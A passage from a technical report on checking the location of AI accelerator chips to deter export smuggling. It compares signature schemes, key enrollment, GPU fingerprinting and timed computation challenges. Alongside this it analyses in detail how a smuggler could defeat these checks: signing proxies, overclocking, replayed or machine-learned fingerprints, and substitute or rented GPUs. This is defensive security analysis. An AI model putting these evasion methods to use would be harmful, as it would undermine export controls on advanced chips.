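| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 bytes | 2 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 3,309 bytes | 3 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 bytes | 4 |
| SLH-DSA-128s | 7,856 bytes | 6 |
| SLH-DSA-128f | 17,088 bytes | 12 |
| SLH-DSA-256f | 49,856 bytes | 35 |

The time needed to send a larger signature would not by itself ruin a timed exchange. Three extra packets take about 36 microseconds to send at a gigabit per second, equivalent to 5 km of distance. The larger SLH-DSA signatures are more of a problem because they add another round trip, since a new internet connection typically sends about ten packets and then waits for an acknowledgment.

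Signing time is a bigger problem. An ordinary server processor can usually produce an ML-DSA signature in well under a millisecond, but the time varies. The algorithm makes a candidate signature, and if the candidate would leak information about the key, discards it and tries again. ML-DSA-87 needs about four attempts on average, and about one signature in a hundred needs more than 15. Suppose the small processor inside a GPU takes 2 milliseconds per attempt. An operator who timed only one reply would have to allow 30 milliseconds for signing, but a signature that succeeds on the first attempt takes only 2. The 28 milliseconds of slack would be enough for a relay to reach Shenzhen over straight fiber. Keeping the fastest of 20 replies mostly solves this, because at least one will almost certainly need only one attempt.

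SLH-DSA's small versions take roughly a tenth of a second or more to sign on a server processor. Avoine and colleagues exclude timed signatures from their survey because signing times vary, citing a smartcard that takes 100 milliseconds with a variation of 0.1%. That variation corresponds to a distance error of only 15 km, which an export check could tolerate.

But a smuggler could also make the chip run faster. Hancke and Kuhn worry about this attack on smartcards, which take their clock signal from the reader. If a smuggler in Shenzhen overclocked a GPU by 30%, a 100-millisecond signature would take 77 milliseconds. The 23 milliseconds saved would exceed the 17.3 milliseconds that light needs to travel to Singapore and back. With a 3-millisecond signature, the same overclocking would save only 0.7 milliseconds.

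The signature should therefore come after the timed phase, as in Brands and Chaum's design. It can then be as large and slow as necessary, so an operator could even choose SLH-DSA for its more conservative security assumptions. The chip can commit to its secret bits with a hash, which a quantum computer cannot practically break.

### Support in standards and chips

Standards for signing with these algorithms already exist. Nvidia's GPUs send their attestation reports using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry group DMTF. Version 1.4, described in DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025), adds the signature algorithms ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. It also adds ML-KEM, a quantum-resistant way for two parties to agree on a secret key. A device can store up to eight certificate chains for each signature algorithm, so a GPU could keep its P-384 certificate alongside a new ML-DSA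 one. Version 1.4 does not allow an old and a new algorithm to be combined in one negotiation, so an operator who didn't fully trust ML-DSA would have to ask for two separate signatures.

DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025) also includes messages for opening a session with a secret key that both sides already share. The landmark server could time MACs inside such a session, provided the GPU never released the session key.

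Other standards are moving in the same direction. *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats* (Milburn, 2026) reports that the specification for trusted platform modules now includes ML-DSA and ML-KEM. A July 2025 proposal to IEEE 802, the Ethernet and Wi-Fi standards committee, would add ML-DSA but not SLH-DSA to the committee's device identity standard.

Hardware is further behind. When DMTF released the new version of SPDM, StorageNewsletter quoted an Intel architect who called post-quantum resilience a goal for the company's platforms "in the coming years". Nvidia's public verification code for the H100 follows SPDM 1.1, which predates the protocol's support for post-quantum algorithms.

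New firmware could probably enable an H100 to calculate ML-DSA signatures, but the chip would also need a new secret. ML-DSA can generate a key from a 32-byte seed. This seed has to come from the chip's random number generator or from a secret other than the private key already in its fuses. If the seed were derived from that private key, anyone who recovered the old key with a quantum computer could derive the new one in the same way.

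### Keys that expire

A chip could also keep using elliptic curves and replace its keys before anyone could break them. By the rough estimate given earlier, a fast quantum computer might need a little over an hour to recover a 384-bit key. If the chip created a new key every ten minutes and landmark servers rejected the old ones, each key would expire before an attacker could recover it. The ten minutes must start when the public key leaves the chip, since the attacker can begin work then.

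But a landmark server accepts a new key only if a key it already trusts has certified it. SPDM has allowed devices to certify temporary keys with a permanent one since version 1.2, and Nvidia's attestation keys work in much the same way. If the permanent key is also an elliptic-curve key, the attacker can ignore the temporary keys, spend as long as necessary breaking the permanent one, and then certify a new ten-minute key whenever the proxy needs it. Every certificate in the chain has to be unforgeable for as long as landmark servers accept it, so in practice the long-lived ones need post-quantum signatures.

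Alternatively, each temporary key could sign its successor. The landmark server would record the new key before the old one expired, so recovering the old key later would not help an attacker. This could work without a post-quantum algorithm, but a chip that went offline for more than ten minutes would have no valid key to sign the next one. Keys that lasted a day would make outages easier to handle but would protect only against slower quantum computers.

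If the current key were stored only in memory that loses its contents without power, a smuggler would break the chain by switching the chip off to ship it to Shenzhen or cut it open. This fragility would help against smugglers, but a power failure at an honest data center would also break the chain, and the operator would then need another way to identify its chips.

Temporary keys are more useful for the timed pings. If the GPU and the landmark server agree on an elliptic-curve session key and finish the pings within seconds, an attacker who recovers that key an hour later cannot use it to forge the pings. Only the proof of identity at the start of the session has to resist a quantum computer.

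The table compares these options, assuming that nobody can forge the chip's firmware.

| What authenticates the reply | Quantum computer | Physical extraction | Theft of the operator's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elliptic-curve signature | Fails | Fails | Survives |
| Shared secret installed at the factory | Survives | Fails | Fails |
| Shared secret from an elliptic-curve exchange | Fails | Fails | Fails |
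| Post-quantum signature | Survives | Fails | Survives |
| Short-lived elliptic-curve keys with post-quantum certificates | Survives if keys expire soon enough | Fails | Survives |

### New keys for chips already sold

A manufacturer can put a post-quantum key into a chip before it leaves the factory and record which chip received the key. For a chip already in a data center, someone has to establish that the new key belongs to that chip.

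The natural method is for chip X to generate a new key pair and sign the new public key with its old device key. SPDM has standard messages for requesting and installing certificates. This method fails if the smuggler has already recovered the old key, because the proxy in Singapore can then generate its own ML-DSA key, sign the request as chip X, and receive a genuine certificate. The location check would from then on accept the proxy as chip X, even though the new signature scheme is sound.

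The operator might notice if two devices tried to enroll as chip X, which would protect an honest owner whose chip's identity someone else had taken. But a smuggler can avoid this check by keeping the real chip from enrolling.

#### Before the break

Enrolling new keys is easiest while the old ones are still secure. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that manufacturers could add location verification to existing chips with a firmware update that gives each chip a unique secret key. The same update could install a post-quantum key. Ideally, each chip would generate this key itself, because a smuggler could record a key sent under elliptic-curve encryption and decrypt it later.

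The chip does not have to be in the right place when it enrolls. If chip X is already in Shenzhen and enrolls from there, its new key is inside the real chip, so later timed checks can expose the move. If the smuggler keeps it from enrolling, the operator has a missing chip to investigate.

Nobody knows when to stop accepting the old keys, since a government with a working quantum computer might keep it secret. The manufacturer would have to choose a cutoff date well before it expected anyone to be able to forge the old signatures, and publish a dated list of the enrolled keys so that nobody could add a forged enrollment later. Some honest chips would miss the date because they were in storage or their owners ignored the update. The method also doesn't protect against the use of keys that smugglers have already physically extracted.

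#### In person

For chips that miss the cutoff, an inspector could supervise the enrollment. Avellar and Grunewald describe on-site inspections and random return requests, in which an owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a US embassy or similar office. They propose both as ways to confirm a chip's location, but either would also be a chance to install a new key.

The inspector should connect the GPU to their own trusted computer. If the owner's server carried the messages, it could pass the request to a proxy elsewhere in the building. Using the inspector's computer makes even a signature from the old key useful again, because the smuggler would have to hide the proxy inside something that looks and works like a GPU. A physical fingerprint recorded at the factory could provide further evidence.

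This would be slow for a large cluster. At eight GPUs per server, 10,000 GPUs fill 1,250 servers. If each server took ten minutes, one inspector would need about five weeks, and removing GPUs to test them on separate equipment would take much longer. Waiting for chips to come back for repair is unrealistic. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing center, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, only 45 of the 10,000 chips would come back each year.

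#### New hardware

If smugglers can physically extract a chip's key, enrolling the same chip again with a new key achieves little. The new key would have the same protections as the old one, so smugglers could extract it after the inspector left. The operator would need chips with better protection against tampering.

Adding a secure module to the server would be cheaper than replacing the GPUs but would have the same flaw as a key on the motherboard. Replacing the GPUs would cost about $300 million for a cluster of 10,000, assuming $30,000 each. Few regulators would demand that only to repair a location check, so the GPUs would probably be replaced only as data centers bought newer generations of chips. The older chips would remain in use for years and would still be worth smuggling.

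Enrolling chips before their signatures can be forged is by far the cheapest of these measures, and manufacturers could begin as soon as their chips can hold a suitable key. Inspectors could then concentrate on unenrolled chips.

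## Identifying the chip by its physical fingerprint

Tee and Happel propose that landmark servers recognize a chip by its silicon instead of a key, because some smugglers could read the key out of the chip, perhaps with a focused ion beam or a laser scanning microscope. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same design, which affect how quickly each part of a chip works. These differences produce a measurable pattern called a hardware fingerprint. A smuggler cannot move the differences into a proxy in Singapore, but might be able to imitate the pattern.

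### A new measurement for every check

For chip X, the check would work as follows.

1. Before selling chip X, the manufacturer chooses a set of random numbers, called seeds. It runs a measuring program on the chip with each seed and records the resulting patterns.
2. When chip X is in use, a landmark server picks a seed that it has never sent to this chip, sends it as the challenge, and starts the clock.
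3. Chip X runs the program with that seed and returns the pattern.
4. The landmark server stops the clock. It compares the pattern with the factory record for that seed and checks whether the reply came in time.

The seed makes each check produce a different pattern. Otherwise, a smuggler could save the pattern once and have the proxy send it for every later check.

The program is ordinary software, so a manufacturer could use it without changing its chips. But chips already on the market have no factory record, so someone would have to measure them in person, as they would to enroll a new key late.

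### Racing to a counter

Tee and Happel tested a program in which parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter. A GPU contains many separate processing blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). An H200 has 132. In each round, the seed determines which thread in each SM takes part and how long it waits. Each of these threads then adds one to the counter and records the value it found there, which shows its place in the order of arrival. If the SMs arrive in the order B, A, C, then B records 0, A records 1, and C records 2. The order differs between chips, even with the same seed.

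The program repeats this for many rounds, resynchronizes the whole GPU at intervals, and joins the results into one long list. To measure the distance between two lists, Tee and Happel add up the absolute differences between their corresponding entries. For example, the distance between (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2) is 2.

They rented 24 H200s from a cloud marketplace and ran the program on each GPU 10 times with each of 2 seeds, for 480 runs in total. For each GPU and seed, 8 runs served as the factory record and the other 2 as later checks. The factory record closest to a later check came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. When they used the better match from two runs, they identified every GPU correctly, with a 95% confidence interval that goes down to 98.5%. In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds gave clearly different fingerprints.

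These results are impressive for a simple comparison without machine learning. However, choosing the closest of 24 records is easier than the task a landmark server would face. A proxy might use a GPU that isn't in the records, and this method would still match it to one of them. The server must decide whether a fingerprint is close enough to chip X's own record. Tee and Happel found that runs on the same GPU occasionally differ widely, so a strict threshold would sometimes reject the real chip X, while a loose one would make it easier to imitate.

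Tee and Happel call the program a proof of concept and list three things that need more work. Larger fleets would probably need more measurements per chip, at the factory and in each check. The fingerprints would have to survive transport, power cycles and temperature changes. And nobody has shown that an adversary couldn't speed up the program or simulate the chip.

### A 26-millisecond detour in a 2.9-second run

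Each run takes about 2.9 seconds. The detour from Singapore to Shenzhen and back over straight fiber adds about 26 milliseconds, or 0.9% of the run.

Suppose the operator wants to confirm that chip X is within 500 km. A signal takes 5 milliseconds to travel that distance and back over fiber, so the 2,900-millisecond run time must be predictable to within 5 milliseconds, or 0.17%, even if the network adds no uncertainty.

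A smuggler can also make the program finish sooner. If F is the normal run time and x is the fraction by which the smuggler shortens it, the saved time hides a distance of

d = v × x × F / 2

where v is the speed of light in fiber. Overclocking that cuts the run time by 2% saves 58 milliseconds and hides 5,800 km, more than twice the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. A cut of 0.9% is enough to hide the move to Shenzhen.

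Run times on GPUs in normal use vary by much more than 0.17%. *PRISM* (Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports that when one GPU in Meta's data centers repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, its run times varied by 0.98% to 6.46%, depending on the test. Even the lowest figure would amount to 28 milliseconds in a 2.9-second run, slightly more than the detour to Shenzhen would add. Tee and Happel do not report how much their run times vary. A long run would average out some brief fluctuations, but not the slowdown of a GPU that stays hot for minutes. *PRISM* attributes 76% of the changes in clock frequency in one test to thermal limits.

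Fixing the clock frequency only partly helps. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) describes an experiment in which four A100 GPUs set to the same clock frequency still showed some of the variation. In a related test, the GPUs spent the same number of clock cycles working, to within one part in 100,000, but the slowest one lost time to idle cycles and brief drops in frequency. The landmark server's clock would include that lost time in the measured delay, where it could be mistaken for distance.

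The operator could repeat the check and keep the fastest reply, which would remove most of the accidental delays but wouldn't help against a smuggler who cools the chip better or raises its clock speed. The operator also needs a separate expected time for each chip, because identical calculations took between 1.64% and 14.04% longer on some of Meta's GPUs than on others. A single limit for the whole fleet would have to allow for the slowest honest chip, so a smuggler with a faster chip could hide extra delay within the limit.

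### Shorter programs

The simplest remedy is a shorter program, because a given percentage of variation then hides less distance.

| Run time | Steadiness needed to bound 500 km | Distance hidden by cutting the run time 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | 0.17% | 5,800 km |
| 150 milliseconds | 3.3% | 300 km |
| 10 milliseconds | 50% | 20 km |

The case in the middle row is already realistic. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) showed that a website can distinguish computers with identical hardware by timing small drawing tasks on their GPUs. The paper also describes a faster prototype, in which parts of the GPU race to acquire a lock and the program records the order in which they succeed. This took 150 milliseconds, compared with about 8 seconds for the original method, and identified the right machine 98% of the time among ten desktop computers with Intel graphics. *LockedApart*,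 a poster by Laor and Oren (2025), continued this work with a newer interface that lets websites run general computations on a GPU.

Even 150 milliseconds may be too long because, as with slow signatures, overclocking could hide the move. A GPU running 30% faster would save 35 milliseconds. The program would have to take less than about 75 milliseconds to exclude Shenzhen despite that speed-up, even over a perfect vacuum link. But a shorter program collects less data, so it may distinguish chips less reliably. Nobody has yet demonstrated a program this short on a large set of data center GPUs.

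### Timing the reply separately

Another idea is to time a quick signed reply and let the chip return its fingerprint later, without a tight deadline. But if the smuggler has recovered the key, the proxy in Singapore can give the quick reply while chip X computes a genuine fingerprint in Shenzhen. Both checks pass because nothing shows that the reply and the fingerprint came from the same device.

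The operator might instead measure the chip's speed and subtract its effect. For example, the landmark server could time one run and then a run twice as long. If the chip works at a constant speed, doubling the first reply time and subtracting the second leaves only the travel time. From Shenzhen, the two replies would take 2,926 and 5,826 milliseconds, which correctly gives a travel time of 26 milliseconds. But if the smuggler delays the second reply by 24 milliseconds, the result falls to 2, as if the chip were in Singapore. Subtraction lets a smuggler make the chip seem closer by adding delay, which a single timed reply does not allow.

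Splitting the program into many short pieces, each with its own seed and time limit, might work better. A 2.9-second program could become 290 pieces of 10 milliseconds. A single piece might provide little evidence of which chip ran it, but the landmark server could combine the results from all the pieces to identify the chip. A smuggler who kept chip X in Shenzhen would have to save 26 milliseconds on every piece, which is impossible when a piece takes only 10. This approach would need new tests, because Tee and Happel's program includes a warm-up phase and short pieces may not produce stable patterns.

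### Maps of memory delay

Alpay and Alpay use a different kind of fingerprint. An SM takes longer to fetch data from some parts of a GPU's memory system than from others, partly because the signal has farther to go across the chip. Their program has each SM in turn read from a set of fixed addresses and counts the clock cycles each read takes. This produces a latency map, a table of delays with a row for each SM and a column for each address.

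To test the map's stability, an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU, was run at full load for six hours while its map was measured about once a minute. The median variation was 0.09 cycles, or 0.025% of the average delay, and every map had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. Heavy use did not disturb the fingerprint, but six hours at a steady temperature of about 62 °C provides little evidence of its stability over months or years.

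To test whether maps distinguish chips, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090 with an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. A simple classifier assigned all 358 SMs to the right GPU, even after they removed differences in average speed. But the two products have different numbers of SMs, 170 and 188, so counting the SMs would have distinguished them just as well. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the test does not show that maps can distinguish two GPUs of the same model, and cite earlier research as evidence that maps can.

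*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (Alpay and Başaran, 2026) provides better evidence. They measured two L40s, a data center model, whose average delays differed by less than 0.3 cycles. The two maps had a correlation of only 0.63, and a classifier told them apart every time. This shows that chips of the same model can have different maps, but a sample of two can't show that every chip's map is unique. Alpay and Başaran suggest that part of the difference comes from which SMs the manufacturer disabled. Each L40 uses 142 of the 144 SMs on its die, which allows 10,296 combinations of disabled SMs. If these combinations were the main cause of the difference, many chips in a fleet of 100,000 would have similar maps.

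A fingerprint needs to identify the individual chip, but some identify only the model. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) uses small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic to check that a computation ran on the right kind of GPU. These differences are the same on every GPU of that model. A smuggler could therefore leave one H200 in Singapore and use it to respond to the location checks for every diverted H200.

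### Does the fingerprint close the relay gap?

The fingerprint would close the gap left by network timing if the landmark server timed the reply containing the GPU's map. Alpay and Alpay did not time that reply in their experiment, but they write that "the fingerprint closes that gap" because a nearby proxy cannot reproduce the registered GPU's map.

The location measurements timed only responses from an open port on the server, which the host processor and network card can send without involving the GPU. Measuring the latency map was a separate job with no deadline. Alpay and Alpay then put both results into a certificate protected by hashes, short values that change if anyone alters the data used to compute them.

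A hash can show that nobody changed the two results afterwards, but not that they came from the same place. Suppose a smuggler has an ordinary server in Singapore and chip X in Shenzhen. The server answers the timed connection requests, and the smuggler forwards the measuring program to Shenzhen. Chip X runs it and produces a genuine map, so the smuggler does not need a copy of the map. The smuggler can then put both results in one certificate, and every hash will be correct.

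To close the gap, the landmark server would have to send the GPU an unpredictable challenge and time the reply containing the map. A complete measurement takes about 2.5 seconds, and the detour to Shenzhen would add only about 1% to that, so the problem of run time would return.

The certificate still serves its main purpose, which is to help a customer notice that a cloud provider has swapped a rented GPU for another. Alpay and Alpay say it checks identity and coarse location for cooperative hosts, and a smuggler's host is not cooperative.

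### Replaying a recorded map

A latency map is also easy to replay because it barely changes over time. The smuggler can measure chip X once, store the map on the proxy, and add a little random noise to each copy. The party checking the certificate needs no GPU and sees only a summary of the measurements, so it cannot tell whether they came from a GPU or a file.

The proxy could look up the answers in a table of stored delays, even if the landmark server requested a random selection of SMs and addresses each time. Alpay and Başaran's map of an L40 covers 142 SMs and 256 addresses, or 36,352 delays, which would take about 145 kilobytes to store. If the operator might ask for more addresses, the smuggler could measure those in advance too.

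About 800 numbers are also enough to approximate the whole map closely. The overall average, plus one number for each SM and one for each address, explains 87% of the variation. Adding the product of a second number for each SM and a second number for each address raises this to 98%. Asking about addresses the smuggler has never measured therefore might not help much.

Tee and Happel's seeds are a much better defense against replay. A 32-bit seed allows about 4.3 billion challenges, and recording the responses to all of them would take one GPU almost 400 years, but the operator only has to record the responses it will use.

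Measuring a chip's response to each seed at the factory takes considerable time. Tee and Happel used 8 runs per seed, which took about 23 seconds in total. Checking a chip with a new seed every day for five years would require more than 1,800 seeds and about 12 hours of measurement before sale. Hourly checks would require almost 44,000 seeds and about 12 days. A program that took 150 milliseconds per run would reduce the 12 days to about 15 hours. The manufacturer could also use fewer runs per seed, though this would reduce accuracy.

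The operator must also keep the unused seeds and their patterns secret. Anyone who stole the patterns could put them on a proxy and pass every remaining check without the chip. Fingerprinting thus replaces the secret on the chip with a large secret database elsewhere, much like the shared keys in Hancke and Kuhn's protocol.

### Predicting the response to a new seed

A smuggler does not need to record all of a chip's responses if software can predict them. Researchers have studied this problem for more than a decade in physical unclonable functions (PUFs), circuits designed to give each chip its own responses to challenges. Laor and colleagues compare their GPU fingerprint to the arbiter PUF, a common type that also depends on a race.

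In an arbiter PUF, two signals race through a series of stages. Each challenge bit decides whether the signals cross over at one stage or go straight on, and a circuit at the end outputs one bit to show which signal won. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, far too many to record. But the small delays at each stage simply add up, so the response is

r = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆₄x₆₄)

where each w is a fixed delay difference in that particular chip. Each x is +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate it from the challenge. For example, take a circuit with three stages whose delay differences are 3, −1 and 2. A challenge that gives x values of +1, −1 and −1 produces a total of 3 + 1 − 2 = 2, so the response is +1. Someone who works out the three delays can predict the response to any challenge, and a real arbiter PUF has only a few dozen more.

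*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke et al., 2010) used machine learning to build such models from observed challenges and responses. The result is a program that can impersonate the circuit, and anyone can copy it. *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data* (Rührmair, Sölter et al., 2013) confirmed the attack on real chips, using about four million recorded responses. According to *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs*, 500 responses are enough to build a model that is 90% accurate.

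A model does not have to be perfect, because the real circuit's responses also vary. A temperature change of 45 °C alters almost 5% of an arbiter PUF's responses, so a checker that tolerates such changes will also accept a model that is about 95% accurate. Similarly, a smuggler's model of a GPU would need less accuracy if the operator allowed more variation for honest chips.

Making the circuits more complicated has often provided only temporary protection. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks*, give the example of the Interpose PUF, which was proposed in 2018 and broken in 2020. Another design, from 2020, lasted until 2024. They warn that a circuit with no known attack is not necessarily secure, and that circuits can pass standard randomness tests and still be predictable.

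These results don't show that anyone can model Tee and Happel's program, in which more than a hundred SMs compete and the outcome of one round may affect the next. But the task may be easier than it looks, because the smuggler knows the program and the seed and can therefore calculate how long each thread will wait. The smuggler would still have to estimate how quickly each SM reaches the counter, but judging by the latency maps, a small set of numbers may describe much of that. A simple model could predict the order of arrival by adding the known waiting times to the estimated travel times and sorting the results. Near-ties and interactions between threads would cause errors, and only an experiment could show whether the errors would be few enough for the prediction to pass.

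The smuggler would have plenty of data for such an experiment. Chip X can complete about 30,000 runs a day with any seeds the smuggler chooses, and each run produces a long list instead of a single bit. A proxy would then need to run the finished model within the time limit. A 2.9-second program allows 2.9 seconds for the model's calculation, so a shorter program would also make this attack harder.

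Tee and Happel say that researchers would probably need several rounds of trying to break the program and improving it to establish that it is secure, preferably with inside knowledge of how the GPUs work. They also suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who has modeled some of them must still worry about the others. This could be a good deterrent, but each program needs its own factory measurements. The manufacturer would have to prepare all the secret programs and run them on each chip before sale, because it could not safely add a new one after the chip had left its control.

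Modeling would at least be more work than copying keys. A smuggler who diverted 10,000 chips would need a separate model for each one and enough computing power to run them all on time. The models could all use the same software, though, so most of the effort would go into breaking the first chip.

### Temperature, age and software updates

Fingerprints must also remain recognizable for years. Laor and colleagues found some encouraging evidence that their fingerprints come from the silicon. When they swapped the processors of two computers, the fingerprints moved with the processors, while swapping the hard drives had no effect.

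However, accuracy fell to 50.3% after the ten Intel computers restarted. Some machines' fingerprints stayed stable, while others changed significantly with every restart. In another 24-day test, accuracy declined slightly with two of the three methods. A browser update from Chrome 80 to 81 reduced accuracy from about 90% to 60%, until the researchers trained their classifier on both versions. They found no effect from temperature, but they only tested between 26.4 and 37 °C, which is much cooler than a busy data center GPU.

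A program that runs directly on the GPU should avoid some of these problems, because a browser adds several layers of software that can change. But workload can still matter. Alpay and Başaran trained a classifier to recognize which SM of an L40 had taken a measurement. The classifier was almost always right on an idle GPU but only 8.5% accurate on a busy one. Retraining it on measurements from the busy GPU raised its accuracy to 91.4%.

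One-time seeds make retraining harder. If chip X changes with age, the patterns for all its unused seeds become out of date. The operator can update a pattern only by sending its seed to the chip, which would reveal the seed to a smuggler. Tee and Happel suggest modeling the changes or recording fingerprints under a range of conditions. Recording each seed at five temperatures would take five times as long at the factory, or about two and a half days of measurement per chip for five years of daily checks.

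Pausing a GPU's other work during the check would give more consistent results but could waste a lot of time in a large cluster. When thousands of GPUs train one model together, each step has to wait for the slowest GPU. If an operator checked each of 10,000 GPUs once an hour, all at different times, and each check paused the whole job for 2.9 seconds, the pauses would add up to about eight hours for every hour of training. Checking all the GPUs at once would reduce this to 2.9 seconds an hour, less than 0.1% of the time.

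An inspector who measured the GPU in person, as in a supervised key enrollment, could avoid many of these difficulties by controlling its temperature and software and repeating the measurement as needed. How long the measurement took would not matter, because the inspector would already know where the GPU was.

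## Challenges that need computing power, data or quantum signals near the landmark

A proxy is cheap because signing takes so little computation that one server can answer for 10,000 chips. A landmark server could instead set a task that needs something an ordinary server lacks, such as the speed of an AI chip, a large amount of data, or equipment for measuring single photons. None of these tasks depends on a secret in the chip, so a recovered key would not help with them, but a correct reply also would not identify the chip that sent it.

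| Task | What the clock covers | What a pass proves | What a cheater must put nearby | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy computation | The calculation and the travel | Enough computing power is near | Chips of similar speed | Working code for an A100 GPU, timed from inside the same server |
| Sampling a huge data stream | The reply after the stream and a key meet | A device at the meeting point saw both | A computer at that point, or enough memory around it | Theory |
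| Reading a stored file | The gap between two signed timestamps | A copy of the file is near | A copy of the file | A prototype for file storage |
| Measuring a photon | The reply after a photon and instructions meet | A quantum measurement took place near the claimed point | Optics and photon detectors | Experiments without AI chips |

Of these methods, only timed computation has run on an AI chip, and its designers did not use it to measure distance. It is an inference that any of these methods could be applied to smuggled chips.

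### Timing a calculation on a GPU

*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) presents a timed computation for Nvidia's A100, an older data center GPU. It is meant to show a user that the GPU is running unmodified code. The method does not rely on secrets in the hardware, because attackers have extracted such secrets from other chips. Its core has four steps.

1. The verifier sends the GPU an unpredictable number for each of its 108 SMs, or processing blocks, and starts a clock.
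2. Each SM uses its number to begin a checksum, a running total that the program calculates over its own code. It reads the code in an unpredictable order and mixes each piece into the total.
3. The GPU combines the totals and returns the result.
4. The verifier stops the clock and repeats the calculation to check the result.

The program uses all of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors and registers, so the GPU has no spare capacity for other work. It also alternates additions with bit shifts, and reordering them would almost certainly give the wrong result. A cheater therefore has few ways to save time.

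Over 100 runs, the program took 494.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.9 milliseconds. Ivanov and colleagues set the limit at 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 496.4 milliseconds. They then added one idle instruction to the 428-instruction loop, which the GPU repeats 100,000 times. The average rose to 497.7 milliseconds, and even the fastest run exceeded the limit.

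This is very steady for a GPU, and the allowance of 2.3 milliseconds would hide only 230 km of fiber. However, the verifier was a protected program on the same server's CPU, about 500 nanoseconds from the GPU, and the GPU had no other work. An operator couldn't use that program as a local landmark server, because proving it genuine would again depend on a secret key, this time in the CPU, so the landmark server would have to time the GPU over the network.

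The best timing results also come from a version of the program that does not modify itself as it runs. Ivanov and colleagues intended self-modification as a defense, to make an altered copy harder to run, but the self-modifying version reached only 75% of the GPU's peak speed, leaving capacity that a cheater could use. The missing defense matters less for a location check, because the operator needs to know that a fast chip did the work but not that its code was unmodified.

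### A time budget that excludes Shenzhen

A half-second calculation is too long for a check in Singapore. With 2 milliseconds for local travel, the operator would have to accept replies up to about 498 milliseconds. The round trip to Shenzhen through straight fiber would take 26 milliseconds, so a GPU there would have to finish the calculation in 472 milliseconds. Overclocking might provide the required speed increase of less than 5%, and a newer GPU could provide much more.

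Let W be the time an honest chip needs for the task, j the allowance for variation, and s the number of times faster a chip in Shenzhen could be. If the smuggler has a perfect vacuum link, the task is short enough when

W + 2 + j < W/s + 17.3

with all times in milliseconds. Suppose the operator allows 1 millisecond for variation. If the fastest available chip is twice as fast as the registered one, a 28-millisecond task just meets the condition. A 14-millisecond task meets it however fast the chip in Shenzhen is, because the limit is then 17 milliseconds and the signal alone takes 17.3. Excluding all of China, including Hainan, takes a limit of about 13 milliseconds, which leaves 10 for the task.

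Cutting SAGE's loop from 100,000 repetitions to about 2,000 would reduce its running time to 10 milliseconds, but Ivanov and colleagues did not test such short runs. In a run that short, the delays in starting the program and passing messages through the host would make up a larger share of the total time, and the allowance of 1 millisecond might be too small.

### A site with 600 missing chips

Suppose a company registers 1,000 identical chips at a site in Singapore and diverts 600 of them to Shenzhen. If the landmark server challenges the chips one at a time, one chip left in Singapore can answer for all 1,000. The operator should challenge them all at once, with a different 10-millisecond task for each chip and a 13-millisecond limit for each answer.

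The 400 remaining chips can each finish one task in time, so 600 replies will be missing or late. Even if the chips could divide the work perfectly, they would need 25 milliseconds to finish all 1,000 tasks. The company could forward 600 tasks to Shenzhen, but no reply from there could arrive within 17.3 milliseconds.

With SAGE's original half-second task, the same site might pass. The 400 chips would need more than 1.2 seconds to do all the work themselves, but the diverted chips could return their share after about 520 milliseconds. Challenging the chips simultaneously is useful only if the task is also too short to send abroad without a detectable delay.

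The challenges must arrive close together. If they were spread evenly over 25 milliseconds or more, no more than 400 would arrive in any 10 milliseconds, and the 400 chips could keep up by starting new tasks as they finished old ones. Sending 1,000 small packets over a one-gigabit connection takes about half a millisecond, so sending the challenges close together should be manageable.

If the operator repeats the test, it should count the timely replies in each round and keep the highest count. Keeping each chip's fastest reply, as in an ordinary distance check, would not work because the site could answer for a different 400 registered chips in each round. After three rounds, all 1,000 would have a timely reply on record. Network delays can make the highest count too low, but this site cannot exceed 400 without substitute chips.

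### Substitute chips

A high count proves that there is enough computing power near the landmark server, but the smuggler could provide that power with other hardware. Chips three times as fast could each complete three tasks within the limit, so 200 of them would replace the 600 missing chips. SAGE avoids this problem by assuming that the verifier knows the exact GPU model and clock speed, and that the cheater has no faster GPU. Both assumptions could fail at a smuggler's site.

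Putting newer AI chips in Singapore to hide older ones in Shenzhen would usually make little sense. Cheaper hardware that does well on the test is a bigger risk. SAGE's checksum uses simple integer arithmetic, which gaming GPUs also do quickly, so a smuggler might replace expensive AI chips in Singapore with gaming cards.

A task that depends on fast memory would be harder to imitate. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second from its memory, or 48 gigabytes in 10 milliseconds. An RTX 5090 reads about 1.8 terabytes a second, so it would need 27 milliseconds to read the same data, which would not all fit in its memory. Three such cards might share the task, but the smuggler would have to buy 1,800 cards to replace 600 chips. The cards would still cost less than 600 more H200s, but far more than running a signing proxy.

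The smuggler could also rent substitute GPUs. If the limit is 13 milliseconds and the work takes 10, 3 are left for the signal's round trip, so GPUs up to 300 km away over fiber could help, including those in the data centers of Johor, just across the Malaysian border. At $2 an hour per GPU, renting 600 for one hour a day would cost about $440,000 a year. Surprise checks would force the smuggler to keep them available around the clock, which would cost about $10.5 million a year, more than half the price of buying 600 chips at $30,000 each.

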